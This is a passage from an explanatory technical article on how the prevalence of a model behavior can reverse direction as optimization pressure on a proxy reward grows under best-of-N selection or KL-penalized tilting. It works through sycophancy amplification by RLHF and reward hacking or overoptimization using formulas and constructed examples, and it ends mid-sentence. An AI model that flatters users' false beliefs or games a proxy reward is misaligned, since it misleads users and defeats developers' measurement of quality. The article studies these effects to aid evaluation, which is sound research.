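# Behaviors That Reverse Direction as Optimization Pressure on a Reward Increases

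## What it means for a behavior to reverse under optimization

Developers of language models routinely push a model's responses toward high scores on a reward, a number that represents how good a response is. They either train the model or draw several responses and keep the one that scores best. Both methods change the share of responses that show a given behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, writing at great length, or getting the answer right. As optimization pressure increases, that share can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

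A constructed case gives an idea of how far apart two tests can land. A developer draws seven answers to a question, scores them and returns the top one. An unwanted behavior that was common in the model's ordinary answers has almost vanished from the returned ones. The developer then draws 1,000 answers instead of seven, with the same model, the same question and the same scores, and now almost every returned answer shows the behavior. The example behind this case comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who have the two groups of answers the other way round, so that the behavior grows at first and recedes later. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's judgments.)

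### The base policy and the proxy reward

A language model samples its response to a prompt from a probability distribution. The *base policy* is this distribution before any optimization against the reward. *Behavior prevalence* is the fraction of a model's responses that show a given behavior, and its value under the base policy is the base rate. For a single prompt, prevalence is the probability that a response shows the behavior, and for a set of prompts it is the average of those probabilities. Shapira and colleagues define a model's sycophancy this way. They take prompts in which the user holds a false belief and average the probability that the response endorses it.

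Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers usually learn the reward from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model*, often a language model refitted to output a single number, assigns each response a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

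P(a person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal scores split the votes evenly. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other is predicted to get 73% of the votes, and one that scores 2 points higher is predicted to get 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

The resulting score is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for *true quality*, such as correctness or helpfulness, and reflects any errors or omissions in the comparisons. Researchers can check true quality directly for mathematics problems. Elsewhere, they often substitute the score of a second, trusted reward model, which they call the *gold reward*. For instance, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label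 pairs of responses, and trained much smaller proxies (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on those labels.

### Two ways of applying pressure

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a method pushes responses toward high proxy reward. *Best-of-N* selection draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model. N sets the pressure. At N = 1, the method is the same as sampling from the base policy, and increasing N raises the expected proxy reward of the returned response.

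Training changes the model instead. Left to maximize the proxy reward alone, it would end up producing only the top-scoring response to each prompt, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The policy π that training aims for maximizes

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ base policy)

where KL is a measure of distance that the next part explains. A large β makes the penalty cheap and the pressure strong. If π can be any distribution at all, this problem has an exact solution, the *tilted policy*: multiply each response's base probability by exp(β × reward), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

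Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with base probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer one scores 2 points higher. At β = 1, the rarer response's weight relative to the other grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and its probability rises from 10% to 45%. At β = 3, the factor is e⁶ ≈ 403 and the probability is 98%. In practice, training a neural network with finite compute only approximates the tilted policy.

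Some authors put β in front of the KL term, so their weight is exp(reward/β) and a small β means strong pressure. Others drop the penalty and fix a *KL budget*, the largest distance they will allow. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, showed that the best policy within a budget is also a tilted policy, with the exponent scaled up until the policy reaches the budget. They also proved that best-of-N comes close to this policy for long responses when N is about e raised to the budget. This second result relies on two strong simplifications, that the model picks each token independently of the others and that the reward adds up token by token.

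Best-of-N and tilting use the reward differently. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change which sample it selects. The tilted policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

### KL divergence in nats

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same responses. It is the average, over responses that the optimized policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If a method discards every response below a threshold that one in ten base responses passes, each surviving response becomes ten times as likely, and the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. If one in a thousand passes, the divergence is 6.9 nats.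 In the example with two responses, the divergence is 0.41 nats at β = 1 and 2.15 nats at β = 3.

For best-of-N there is a well-known formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the fraction of base responses that a given response outscores. The response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). It could be any of the N draws, so best-of-N multiplies its base probability by N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of that factor is log N + (N − 1) log u. Among winning responses log u averages −1/N, so the average logarithm, which is the KL divergence from the base distribution, is log N − (N − 1)/N.

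The calculation treats the responses as a continuum, with no tied scores and no single response having a noticeable probability. Many papers still used the result as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one scored higher than the other. For any N, selection can at most raise the better answer's probability from 1/2 to 1, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

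| N | log N − (N − 1)/N | True KL with two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

Ties have the same effect as a small set of responses. Suppose the reward is pass or fail, half of all base responses pass, and the method breaks ties at random. The model may have millions of distinct responses, but selection can only shift probability from the failing half to the passing half, so the right-hand column applies unchanged.

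The formula's accuracy depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues bound its error by 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single response. At N = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response has a probability above about one in twenty million. A prompt for an essay should meet that condition easily, but a prompt like "What is the capital of France?" does not. In their tests with a 9-billion-parameter model, the formula was already loose for such prompts at around 20 draws. More recent work such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the expression as an upper bound. Older graphs that use it for the horizontal axis may therefore place a reversal at a larger KL divergence than the policy had reached.

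### Turning point and baseline crossing

A plot of prevalence against pressure starts at the base rate, where N = 1 or β = 0. A *turning point* is a pressure at which prevalence switches from rising to falling, or vice versa. A *baseline crossing* is a pressure at which prevalence passes back through the base rate.

People easily confuse the turning point, where a behavior starts to become less common, with the baseline crossing, where its rate falls below that of the unoptimized model. Suppose a behavior has a base rate of 20%. Under best-of-N, it rises to 60% at N = 16, then falls to 45% at N = 128 and 20% around N = 2,000, and keeps falling after that. The turning point is at N = 16 and the baseline crossing is near N = 2,000. Between them, the behavior becomes less common as pressure grows but remains more common than in the unoptimized model. Someone who compares N = 64 with N = 128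 will report that more optimization reduces the behavior, while someone who compares N = 128 with the base policy will report that optimization has more than doubled it. Both are right, so a safety decision could depend on which comparison was made.

Once a curve has left the base rate, it must turn before it can cross back, and it may turn without ever crossing. In one model from *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the proxy reward is true quality, which is confined to a fixed range, plus a random error that is independent of quality and occasionally enormous. As N grows, the average quality of the selected answer rises, peaks and then falls back toward the base average. It cannot fall below that average, because when errors are independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors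 instead vary most among poor answers, average quality can end up below the base average. The two cases can look similar just after the peak.

In the opening case, the developer stopped at seven draws, near a turning point, where the curve is at about its most reassuring value. The curve crosses the baseline somewhere between seven and 1,000 draws.

### True quality as one case of the general question

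Most of the literature on such reversals is about a single quantity, true quality. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the experiments that shaped this work in 2023. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the result, gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL budget, then declines past some budget. This is usually called overoptimization or reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats the "characteristic rise-and-fall pattern" of best-of-N as familiar to its readers.

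This is formally the same question, with quality in place of the behavior. If quality means correctness, average quality is the prevalence of correct answers. When it rises and then falls, the prevalence of wrong answers falls and then rises, as in the opening case.

True quality often rises and then falls as optimization pressure grows, but not always. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible courses in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement (which they call "reward grokking"), and decline from the outset. Their "hacking threshold" is the turning point in the second. An imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily lead to any particular course. Wahi (2026) gives a simple example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*: a proxy that overrates every response by the same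 amount still ranks them perfectly, so the error doesn't affect best-of-N. Decline from the outset may do more damage than a late peak, but it involves no reversal, so a test at small N would show the correct direction.

Other behaviors may reverse at a different optimization pressure than quality does. For example, long answers could keep getting more common well after correctness has peaked. The pressure that maximizes quality therefore may not be the one that minimizes sycophancy or other unwanted behaviors.

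### Changes of direction with model size or with the prompt

A behavior can be plotted against variables other than optimization pressure, such as model size. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy tends to rise with model scale. Each size has its own base policy and usually its own training history, so the points on such a curve come from different starting distributions. A behavior could increase from small models to large ones and still fall steadily with N within each model. A U-shaped curve over model size is therefore not evidence of a turning point in N or β.

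Differences between prompts are harder to distinguish from the effect of pressure. Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts by the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of responses that agree with the user's false belief minus the average reward of responses that correct it. Best-of-N made sycophancy more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap. This is a difference between prompts at the same pressure, and it can occur without the sycophancy rate on any single prompt changing direction as pressure increases.

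Averaging over prompts can still produce a reversal when the behavior becomes more common on some prompts and less common on others. Suppose two prompts have equal weight. On the first, half the base responses show the behavior, and all of those outscore the rest. Its prevalence under best-of-N is 1 − 0.5^N, which rises quickly to nearly 100%. On the second, all but one in a thousand responses show the behavior, and the exceptions have the highest scores, so prevalence is 0.999^N, which falls slowly. The average starts at 75%, reaches 99% at N = 10 and falls to 68% at N = 1,000. It has a turning point and crosses its baseline, although each prompt's curve moves in only one direction. The reversal is real for someone who only cares about the overall rate, but they would need the separate curves to predict how the behavior will change on a particular prompt.

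## How a reversal arises when reward is traded against KL divergence

A behavior's average over prompts can reverse even when the behavior doesn't reverse on any single prompt. It can also reverse on a single prompt, and for the tilted policy we can work out exactly when. Shapira and colleagues derived most of the results needed for this. They treat the reward as fixed and assume that training reaches the tilted policy exactly, so only β changes.

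### The change in prevalence as a covariance

Take one prompt. Let g be 1 for a response that shows the behavior and 0 for one that doesn't, let r be the response's reward, and let p be the base rate. To rescale the tilted policy's probabilities, divide by Z(β), the average of exp(βr) over base responses. Prevalence at pressure β is therefore

P(β) = E[g × exp(βr)] / Z(β)

where E is an average over base responses. Now subtract the base rate, p = E[g], and put everything over the same denominator:

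P(β) − p = (E[g × exp(βr)] − E[g] × E[exp(βr)]) / Z(β)

The numerator is the covariance of g and exp(βr) under the base policy. Since Z(β) is positive, the behavior is more common than in the base policy exactly when this covariance is positive. This can happen even if nobody meant to reward the behavior, as long as responses with the behavior have a higher average exp(βr) than responses overall.

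For a yes/no behavior the covariance has a simpler form. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) among base responses with the behavior, and m₀ the same average among those without it. These averages are called exponential moments. Then Z(β) = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, and a line of algebra gives

P(β) − p = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(β)

Only the difference m₁ − m₀ can change sign, so a baseline crossing is a positive β at which the two exponential moments are equal.

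At small β, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr. The difference m₁ − m₀ is then close to β times the mean reward gap, and Z(β) is close to 1, so

P(β) − p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × mean reward gap

Under weak optimization, then, a behavior becomes more common on a prompt if responses that show it score higher on average. For a set of prompts, the initial change in average prevalence depends on the average of p(1 − p) × gap, which can have a different sign from the average gap. Suppose the behavior has a base rate p of 1% and a gap of +2 on one prompt, and a base rate of 50% and a gap of −0.1 on another. The average gap is +0.95, but the initial slopes are +0.020 and −0.025, so the average prevalence falls at first.

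Shapira and colleagues prove that the small-β prediction holds for β up to some positive value. That value depends on the rest of the reward distribution and may be very small.

### The slope at any pressure

The same paper contains a lemma about the slope of the curve, which is more useful for locating a turning point. Differentiating P(β) with the quotient rule gives

dP/dβ = covariance of g and r under the tilted policy at that β

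This covariance is taken over the tilted policy's responses and uses the reward itself, not its exponential. For a yes/no behavior, it equals P(1 − P) times the mean reward gap under the tilted policy rather than the base policy. A turning point is a β at which this gap crosses zero.

The gap changes with β because tilting also acts within each group. As β grows, the highest-scoring responses make up a larger share of their group, which raises the group's average reward. The average rises faster when the group's scores are more spread out. A group that starts with a lower average can therefore catch up if it has more high-scoring responses. Its prevalence falls until its average equals the other group's, and then starts to rise.

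The lemma is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970. The Price equation relates the change in a trait's average over one generation to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same equation for language models, with reproductive success replaced by the ratio of a response's probability after a training step to its probability before. If the step is a small increase Δβ in β, this ratio is about 1 + Δβ(r − average r), and the equation reduces to the lemma. The equation also holds for training steps that are far from an exact tilt, so it can be used on real training runs.

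Soubki and colleagues tested this on a half-billion-parameter model, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Questions came with hints from another person, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. When hints were right at least half the time, five of nine runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, wrong hints had almost no effect at the end of training. The covariances summed over the 100 updates matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.016, on a scale where 1 would mean following every wrong hint.

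The close match is weaker evidence for a theory than it sounds, because the equation is true by algebra. The experiment shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate the covariance well, but the covariance has to be measured again at every step. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and say that it doesn't forecast a training run. In a second experiment, they tracked internal features of a larger model. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, but they levelled off after three to five updates while the model's accuracy kept improving. The initial covariance predicted the direction of the change but was little help in predicting when it would stop.

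### What mean, variance and skew each do

To see a reversal coming, one needs the whole curve in terms of the base policy. Odds make this easy. Dividing the share of responses with the behavior by the share without it cancels Z(β):

P/(1 − P) = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀

Taking logarithms,

log-odds at β = log-odds in the base policy + K₁(β) − K₀(β)

where K₁ = log m₁ and K₀ = log m₀. There is a Bayesian way to read this. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. The shift K₁ − K₀ is then the weight of that evidence for "this response shows the behavior", added to the prior log-odds as in any Bayesian update.

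The logarithm of an exponential moment is known as a cumulant generating function, because its power series in β has the distribution's cumulants as coefficients. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the upper tail is longer than the lower one. So the shift in log-odds is

β × (mean gap) + β²/2 × (variance gap) + β³/6 × (third-cumulant gap) + …

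with every gap taken as the group with the behavior minus the group without it.

The mean gap dominates when β is small. As β grows, the variance gap dominates, and it favors whichever group has more variable scores. If both groups' rewards are normally distributed, all cumulants beyond the second are zero, so the curve is a parabola. Suppose responses with the behavior have a mean reward of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and the others have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.5. The shift in log-odds is then 0.5β − 0.25β², which peaks at β = 1, returns to zero at β = 2, and is −2 at β = 4. From a base rate of 50%, prevalence rises to 56% at β = 1, returns to 50% at β = 2, and falls to 12% at β = 4.

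Tilting a normal distribution raises its mean by β times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. At β = 1, the mean of the group with the behavior has risen from 0.5 to 1.5, and the mean of the other group has risen from 0 to 1.5. The means are now equal, so prevalence stops rising and begins to fall. In general, two normal groups produce a reversal only if the group with the lower mean has the larger variance. The turning point is then the absolute difference in means divided by the absolute difference in variances, and prevalence returns to its baseline at twice that β. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) illustrates a counterpart in best-of-N, where wrong answers have more variable scores and eventually overtake the correct ones.

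For the distance from the base policy, there is another short formula. As Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows, the KL divergence of a tilted policy is

KL = β × (average reward under the tilted policy) − log Z(β)

In the normal example with a base rate of 50%, the KL divergence is 0.62 nats at the turning point and 2.5 nats at the crossing. The crossing occurs at twice the β of the turning point but four times the KL divergence.

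The effect of skew scales with β³, so it is negligible at first but can become decisive as β grows. Two groups with the same variance can still produce a reversal if the one with the lower mean has the longer upper tail. If the gaps alternate in sign, prevalence can change direction more than once. Real reward scores seem to be skewed. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each of three randomly chosen prompts, and the amount of skew varied visibly. The plots are only an illustration and don't show how often such differences are large enough to matter.

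Measuring only the means and variances can lead to serious errors under strong optimization. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a related problem, although its distributions represent uncertainty about one response's reward, not the spread of rewards across responses. When ten reward models scored a suspect response, a cautious estimate based only on the mean and variance fell below the lowest of the ten scores.

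### A rare high score

The counterexample that Shapira and colleagues constructed has no smooth distributions in it at all. Responses with the behavior all score 1. Responses without it score 0, except for a small fraction that score much higher. Let half of all base responses show the behavior, and let 1% of the others score 3. The exponential moments are

m₁ = exp(β) and m₀ = 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(3β)

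The mean reward gap is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, strongly in the behavior's favor.

| β | Prevalence of the behavior | Share of all responses that are outliers | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.7% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 0.18 |
| 1.30 | 71% | 10% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 60% | 32% | 1.3 |
| 2.25 | 50% | 45% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 20% | 79% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3% | 97% | 5.0 |

At first the tilt mostly moves probability from responses that score 0 to responses that score 1. The outliers' probability grows fastest, but they are still too rare to have much effect. By β ≈ 1.30 they have grown from 1% to a third of the responses without the behavior. The average reward of that group is then 1, the same as for responses with the behavior, so the behavior's prevalence stops rising and starts to fall. At β ≈ 2.25 the outliers make up 90% of their group, and the behavior is back at its base rate.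 As β increases further, the outliers' share of all responses approaches 100%.

If the labels are swapped so that the outliers are the responses with the behavior, prevalence falls from 50% to 29%, returns to 50%, and reaches 97% at β = 4. Prevalence followed the same course in the opening case, where the developer used best-of-N instead of a tilt.

The cumulant series is a poor approximation here. Using only the means and variances puts the turning point at β ≈ 10.9. Adding the third cumulant lowers the estimate to 2.4, and adding the fourth lowers it to 1.6, while the true value is 1.30. Further terms would eventually give the correct turning point, but not the baseline crossing, because the series stops converging at β ≈ 1.86. The expansion is a good guide to which features of the reward matter first, but for rewards with rare outliers, computing the exponential moments directly is safer.

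The example also shows that the mean gap is a poor guide to how close a reversal is. If the outliers score 10 instead of 3, the mean gap only drops from 0.97 to 0.90, but prevalence now peaks at 54%, at β ≈ 0.24, and falls back to its baseline at β ≈ 0.39.

Estimating the exponential moments requires a sample that includes the outliers. In a sample of 64 responses without the behavior, there is a 53% chance that none of them is a 1-in-100 outlier. Anyone who drew such a sample would conclude that m₀ = 1 at every β and that prevalence rises steadily toward 100%. Rarer outliers are even more likely to be missed. Suppose one in a million of the responses *with* the behavior scores 5. The first peak doesn't move noticeably, and prevalence still falls afterward, but only to about 17% near β = 3.4. It then rises to 69% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 6. An ordinary evaluation of the base policy would not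 find the responses that cause this second reversal.

### Behaviors that are nearly absent or nearly universal

The formula for the change in prevalence contains the factor p(1 − p), which is largest at a base rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. This is because tilting only reweights responses that the base policy already produces, and if they all do the same thing, reweighting them can't change the prevalence. Soubki and colleagues also note that in a simulated policy with a finite list of responses, a trait that no response shows can't increase, however well it would have correlated with reward.

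Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is effectively not amplified in a base policy that is confident in its knowledge, whatever the user says. This is right for moderate pressure. At the peak in the outlier example, tilting multiplies the odds of the behavior by 2.47, which raises a base rate of 50% to 71%, but raises 0.1% only to 0.25% and 99.9% only to 99.96%.

Under strong pressure, a low base rate offers less protection than "effectively eliminates" suggests. The shift in log-odds, K₁ − K₀, doesn't depend on the base rate, and if rewards span 3 points, it can be as large as 3β. A shift of 7 raises a behavior's probability from 0.1% to 52%. Only a base rate of exactly zero rules this out, and a language model gives some probability to practically any text. A behavior too rare to show up in testing may therefore become common at a larger β.

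The base rate doesn't enter K₁ − K₀, so it doesn't affect the β at which prevalence turns or crosses its baseline. It does affect how far the policy has moved by then. In the outlier example, prevalence turns at β ≈ 1.30 whatever the base rate, but the KL divergence at that point is 0.89 nats for a base rate of 1%, 0.35 nats for 50% and 0.006 nats for 99%. At 99%, nearly all responses already score 1, so the tilt barely changes the policy. For two prompts with identical reward distributions within each group, prevalence could therefore turn at the same β but at very different points on a graph with KL on the horizontal axis.

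### From labelers' preferences to the mean reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the mean reward gap for sycophancy back to the human comparisons from which the reward is learned. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first. If the reward model fits people's preferences perfectly, the mean reward gap between responses that agree with the user's false belief and responses that correct it equals the log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing response, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response.

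The average log-odds that labelers prefer a behavior can be negative even when they prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are pleasant and harmless, and labelers prefer them to any correction 60% of the time. The remaining tenth endorse something dangerous, and labelers prefer them only 1% of the time. Labelers then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons. The log-odds are +0.41 for the harmless responses and −4.6 for the dangerous ones, so the mean reward gap between agreement and correction is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09. Weak optimization against this reward therefore makes agreement less common, even though labelers usually prefer it.

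Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%. But the proof lets the rare comparisons be arbitrarily lopsided, and at high win rates they must be extremely so. With two kinds of agreeing response, as above, a win rate of 90% would require the rare kind to win less than about once in 10¹⁹ comparisons, a rate too low for a reward model to learn from any dataset. In practice, the sign of the gap is in doubt only where the usual preference is mild.

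In the available data, people mildly prefer responses that agree more with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much each response in three public preference datasets agreed with the user. People chose the more agreeing response more often than the less agreeing one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three. When ties are excluded, the more agreeing response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, which is close to the 54% in the example.

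These figures include many cases in which the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When the user's claim was false, the results differ across datasets. For false moral and interpersonal claims, preferences favored agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but opposed it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. So humans have no general preference for flattery that would determine the sign of the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted wins and losses without measuring how large each win was, so even the 23.4-point margin doesn't establish the sign for Chatbot Arena, although a positive gap seems likely there.

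Bradley–Terry scores put all responses in a single order, so a reward model that uses them can't fit people's preferences when those form a cycle, as they may. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which labelers prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. Response b agrees with the user, and c and d correct the user. The average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward has a mean gap of −0.07, which favors correction.

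They also prove a limit on how much a poor fit can reduce the mean gap. If the labelers' and the reward model's preference probabilities between agreeing and correcting responses all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the mean gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting those probabilities. The guarantee is weak for mild preferences. With δ = 0.05, an average error of one percentage point lowers the bound by 0.21, more than the log-odds of a 55% preference.

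## How a reversal arises in best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a reversal has to come from how common the behavior is at each rank. Tilting differs because its first effect is determined by the mean reward gap, which depends on how far apart the scores are.

### The rank curve

Sort the base policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction of base responses that a given response outscores. The *rank curve* Q(u) is the share of responses at quantile u that show the behavior. For a question about true quality, Q(u) is the average true quality at that quantile, and everything below applies unchanged. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by N·u^(N−1), as in the derivation of the KL formula, so prevalence is

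P(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

At N = 1 every quantile has the same weight, and P(1) is the base rate. As N grows, more of the weight moves to the top quantiles. The median winner outscores 90.6% of base responses at N = 7 and 99.93% at N = 1,000. For very large N, prevalence approaches the value of Q at the very top of the ranking.

If responses tie and the method breaks ties at random, Q takes its average value across the tied block.

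*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves a similar result for verifiers, which are scorers meant to tell correct answers from wrong ones. On each problem, the verifier's ROC curve determines the accuracy of best-of-N. The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, as the threshold falls. It depends only on the ranking. Its slope at a given threshold is the factor by which a score at that level multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. A rank curve that only rises therefore corresponds to a ROC curve that keeps getting flatter from left to right.

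### The first extra draw

Shapira and colleagues write the effect of best-of-N as a covariance, as they do for tilting. With g equal to 1 for responses that show the behavior and 0 for the rest,

P(N) − p = N × covariance of g and u^(N−1) under the base policy

At N = 2 this simplifies. Let W be the probability that a random response with the behavior outscores a random response without it, with ties counting half. Then

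P(2) − p = p(1 − p) × (2W − 1)

Going from one draw to two makes a behavior more common if W, the probability that a response with it outscores a response without it, is greater than 1/2. In weak tilting, the direction of the change depends on the sign of the mean reward gap, which can be opposite to the sign of 2W − 1.

This happens in the earlier example, where labelers mildly prefer nine in ten agreeing responses and strongly reject the rest. The mean gap is slightly negative, but W is 0.9. From a base rate of 50%, best-of-2 raises agreement to 70%, and best-of-7 raises it to 98%. Tilting at first lowers agreement by a tiny amount, and agreement is back at its baseline by β ≈ 0.1. Still, a little optimization against the same reward can make a behavior more or less common, depending on the method.

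If the behavior is answering correctly, W is the scorer's pairwise accuracy on that prompt, or how often the scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Pairwise accuracy is a common way to grade reward models. W and the base rate together determine exactly how much the second draw helps, but they don't determine the effect of any later draw.

### What one more draw changes

The effect of later draws follows from an identity that Gui and colleagues derive:

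P(N + 1) − P(N) = ∫ u^N × (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in the rank curve at u, positive where the curve rises and negative where it falls.

To derive the formula, suppose we have N responses and draw one more. The new response is returned only if it outscores the current best. If it does, the chance that the returned response shows the behavior changes by Q at the new quantile minus Q at the old one, which is the sum of the rises and falls in Q between them. So a rise or fall at u counts only if the current best is below u, which has probability u^N, and the new draw is above u, which has probability 1 − u.

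The product u^N(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), or roughly 1 − 1/N. It is small for much lower u because the current best has almost certainly passed u already, and for much higher u because the new draw is unlikely to reach u. After 100 responses, a step in Q gets a weight of about 4 × 10⁻³¹ at the median, 0.0037 at quantile 0.99, and 0.0001 at quantile 0.9999. The effect of the eleventh draw therefore depends mostly on how Q changes around the top tenth of the ranking, and the effect of the 1,001st on how Q changes around the top thousandth.

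One pool of scored responses is enough to estimate the curve for every N up to the size of the pool. Sort K responses from lowest to highest score, and let g_j be 1 if the j-th response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The estimate of P(N) is the sum over j of

g_j × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that the j-th response is the best of N responses picked from the pool at random without replacement. Nobody has to run best-of-N separately for each N.

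### Why prevalence can't turn more often than the rank curve

Gui and colleagues use the identity to prove a result they call shape transfer, which limits the number of reversals. As N increases, prevalence changes direction no more times than Q does as u increases. If both change direction the same number of times, their rises and falls come in the same order.

Best-of-N cannot produce a reversal if the share of responses with the behavior only rises or only falls with reward. As N increases, the behavior never becomes less common in the first case or more common in the second. The theorem also holds exactly for estimates from a finite pool, so every turn in the estimated best-of-N curve has a matching turn in the pool's ranking, however noisy the data.

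Prevalence doesn't always reverse when Q does. Suppose a behavior occurs in all responses between the 10th and 60th percentiles of reward and nowhere else. Q rises and then falls, but prevalence under best-of-N is 0.6^N − 0.1^N, which falls from 50% at N = 1 to 35% at N = 2 and keeps falling as N grows.

To prove the single-turn case, suppose Q rises up to some quantile and falls above it. The effect of one more draw is then a sum of positive terms from below that quantile and negative terms from above it. Each time N increases by one, the term at quantile u is multiplied by u, so the negative terms shrink more slowly than the positive ones. Once the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, they continue to do so at every larger N.

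For more turns, the theorem relies on a property of the weights u^N(1 − u) called *total positivity*. In its simplest form, this means that a larger N always shifts relative weight from lower quantiles to higher ones. The full property is a condition on determinants of every size, but there is a proof that doesn't need them:

1. Treat N as a continuous variable, and suppose Q has k turns, the last of them at quantile c.
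2. Divide the effect of one more draw by c^N. This doesn't change where the effect is zero.
3. Differentiate with respect to N. Each term gains a factor of log(u/c), which is negative below c and positive above it. Every sign below c flips, so the last two stretches now have the same sign and one turn has disappeared.
4. By Rolle's theorem, a function has at most one more zero than its derivative.
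5. Repeat until no turns remain. The function left at that point is never zero, so the original had at most k zeros.

Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial, has essentially the same proof.

The same limit applies to tilting on a single prompt, because the weights exp(βr) are also totally positive and dividing by Z(β) doesn't add turns. In the earlier example of two normal groups with different variances, the share of responses with the behavior rises up to a reward of 1.5 and falls above it, so prevalence can turn at most once under either method. A pass/fail reward gives a rank curve with a single step, so it can't cause a reversal on a single prompt.

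### Several prompts at once

For a set of prompts, best-of-N prevalence depends on the average of the prompts' rank curves, and the theorem applies to that average. The average can reverse direction even if no single prompt's curve does. In the first section's pair of prompts, one rank curve steps from 0 to 1 at the median and the other steps from 1 to 0 at quantile 0.999, so their average rises from 0.5 to 1 and then falls back to 0.5. Gui and colleagues point out that the average can reverse several times when a mixture of easy and hard prompts has curves that peak at different quantiles.

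For tilting, the average rank curve isn't enough to predict a reversal, because the gaps between scores may differ across prompts. Suppose that on one prompt all of the higher-scoring half of responses show the behavior and none of the lower-scoring half do, while on a second prompt only the lower-scoring half do. The average rank curve is flat, so best-of-N leaves average prevalence at 50% for every N. But if the two halves are 2 points apart on the first prompt and 0.5 points apart on the second, tilting changes prevalence faster on the first prompt. Average prevalence then rises to 64% at β ≈ 1.4 before it reverses and falls back toward 50%.

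### The outlier example under both methods

The outlier example from the previous section has a simple rank curve. Responses without the behavior fill the bottom 49.5% of the ranking, responses with it fill the next 50%, and the outliers, which lack the behavior, fill the top 0.5%. Q is therefore 0, then 1, then 0, and

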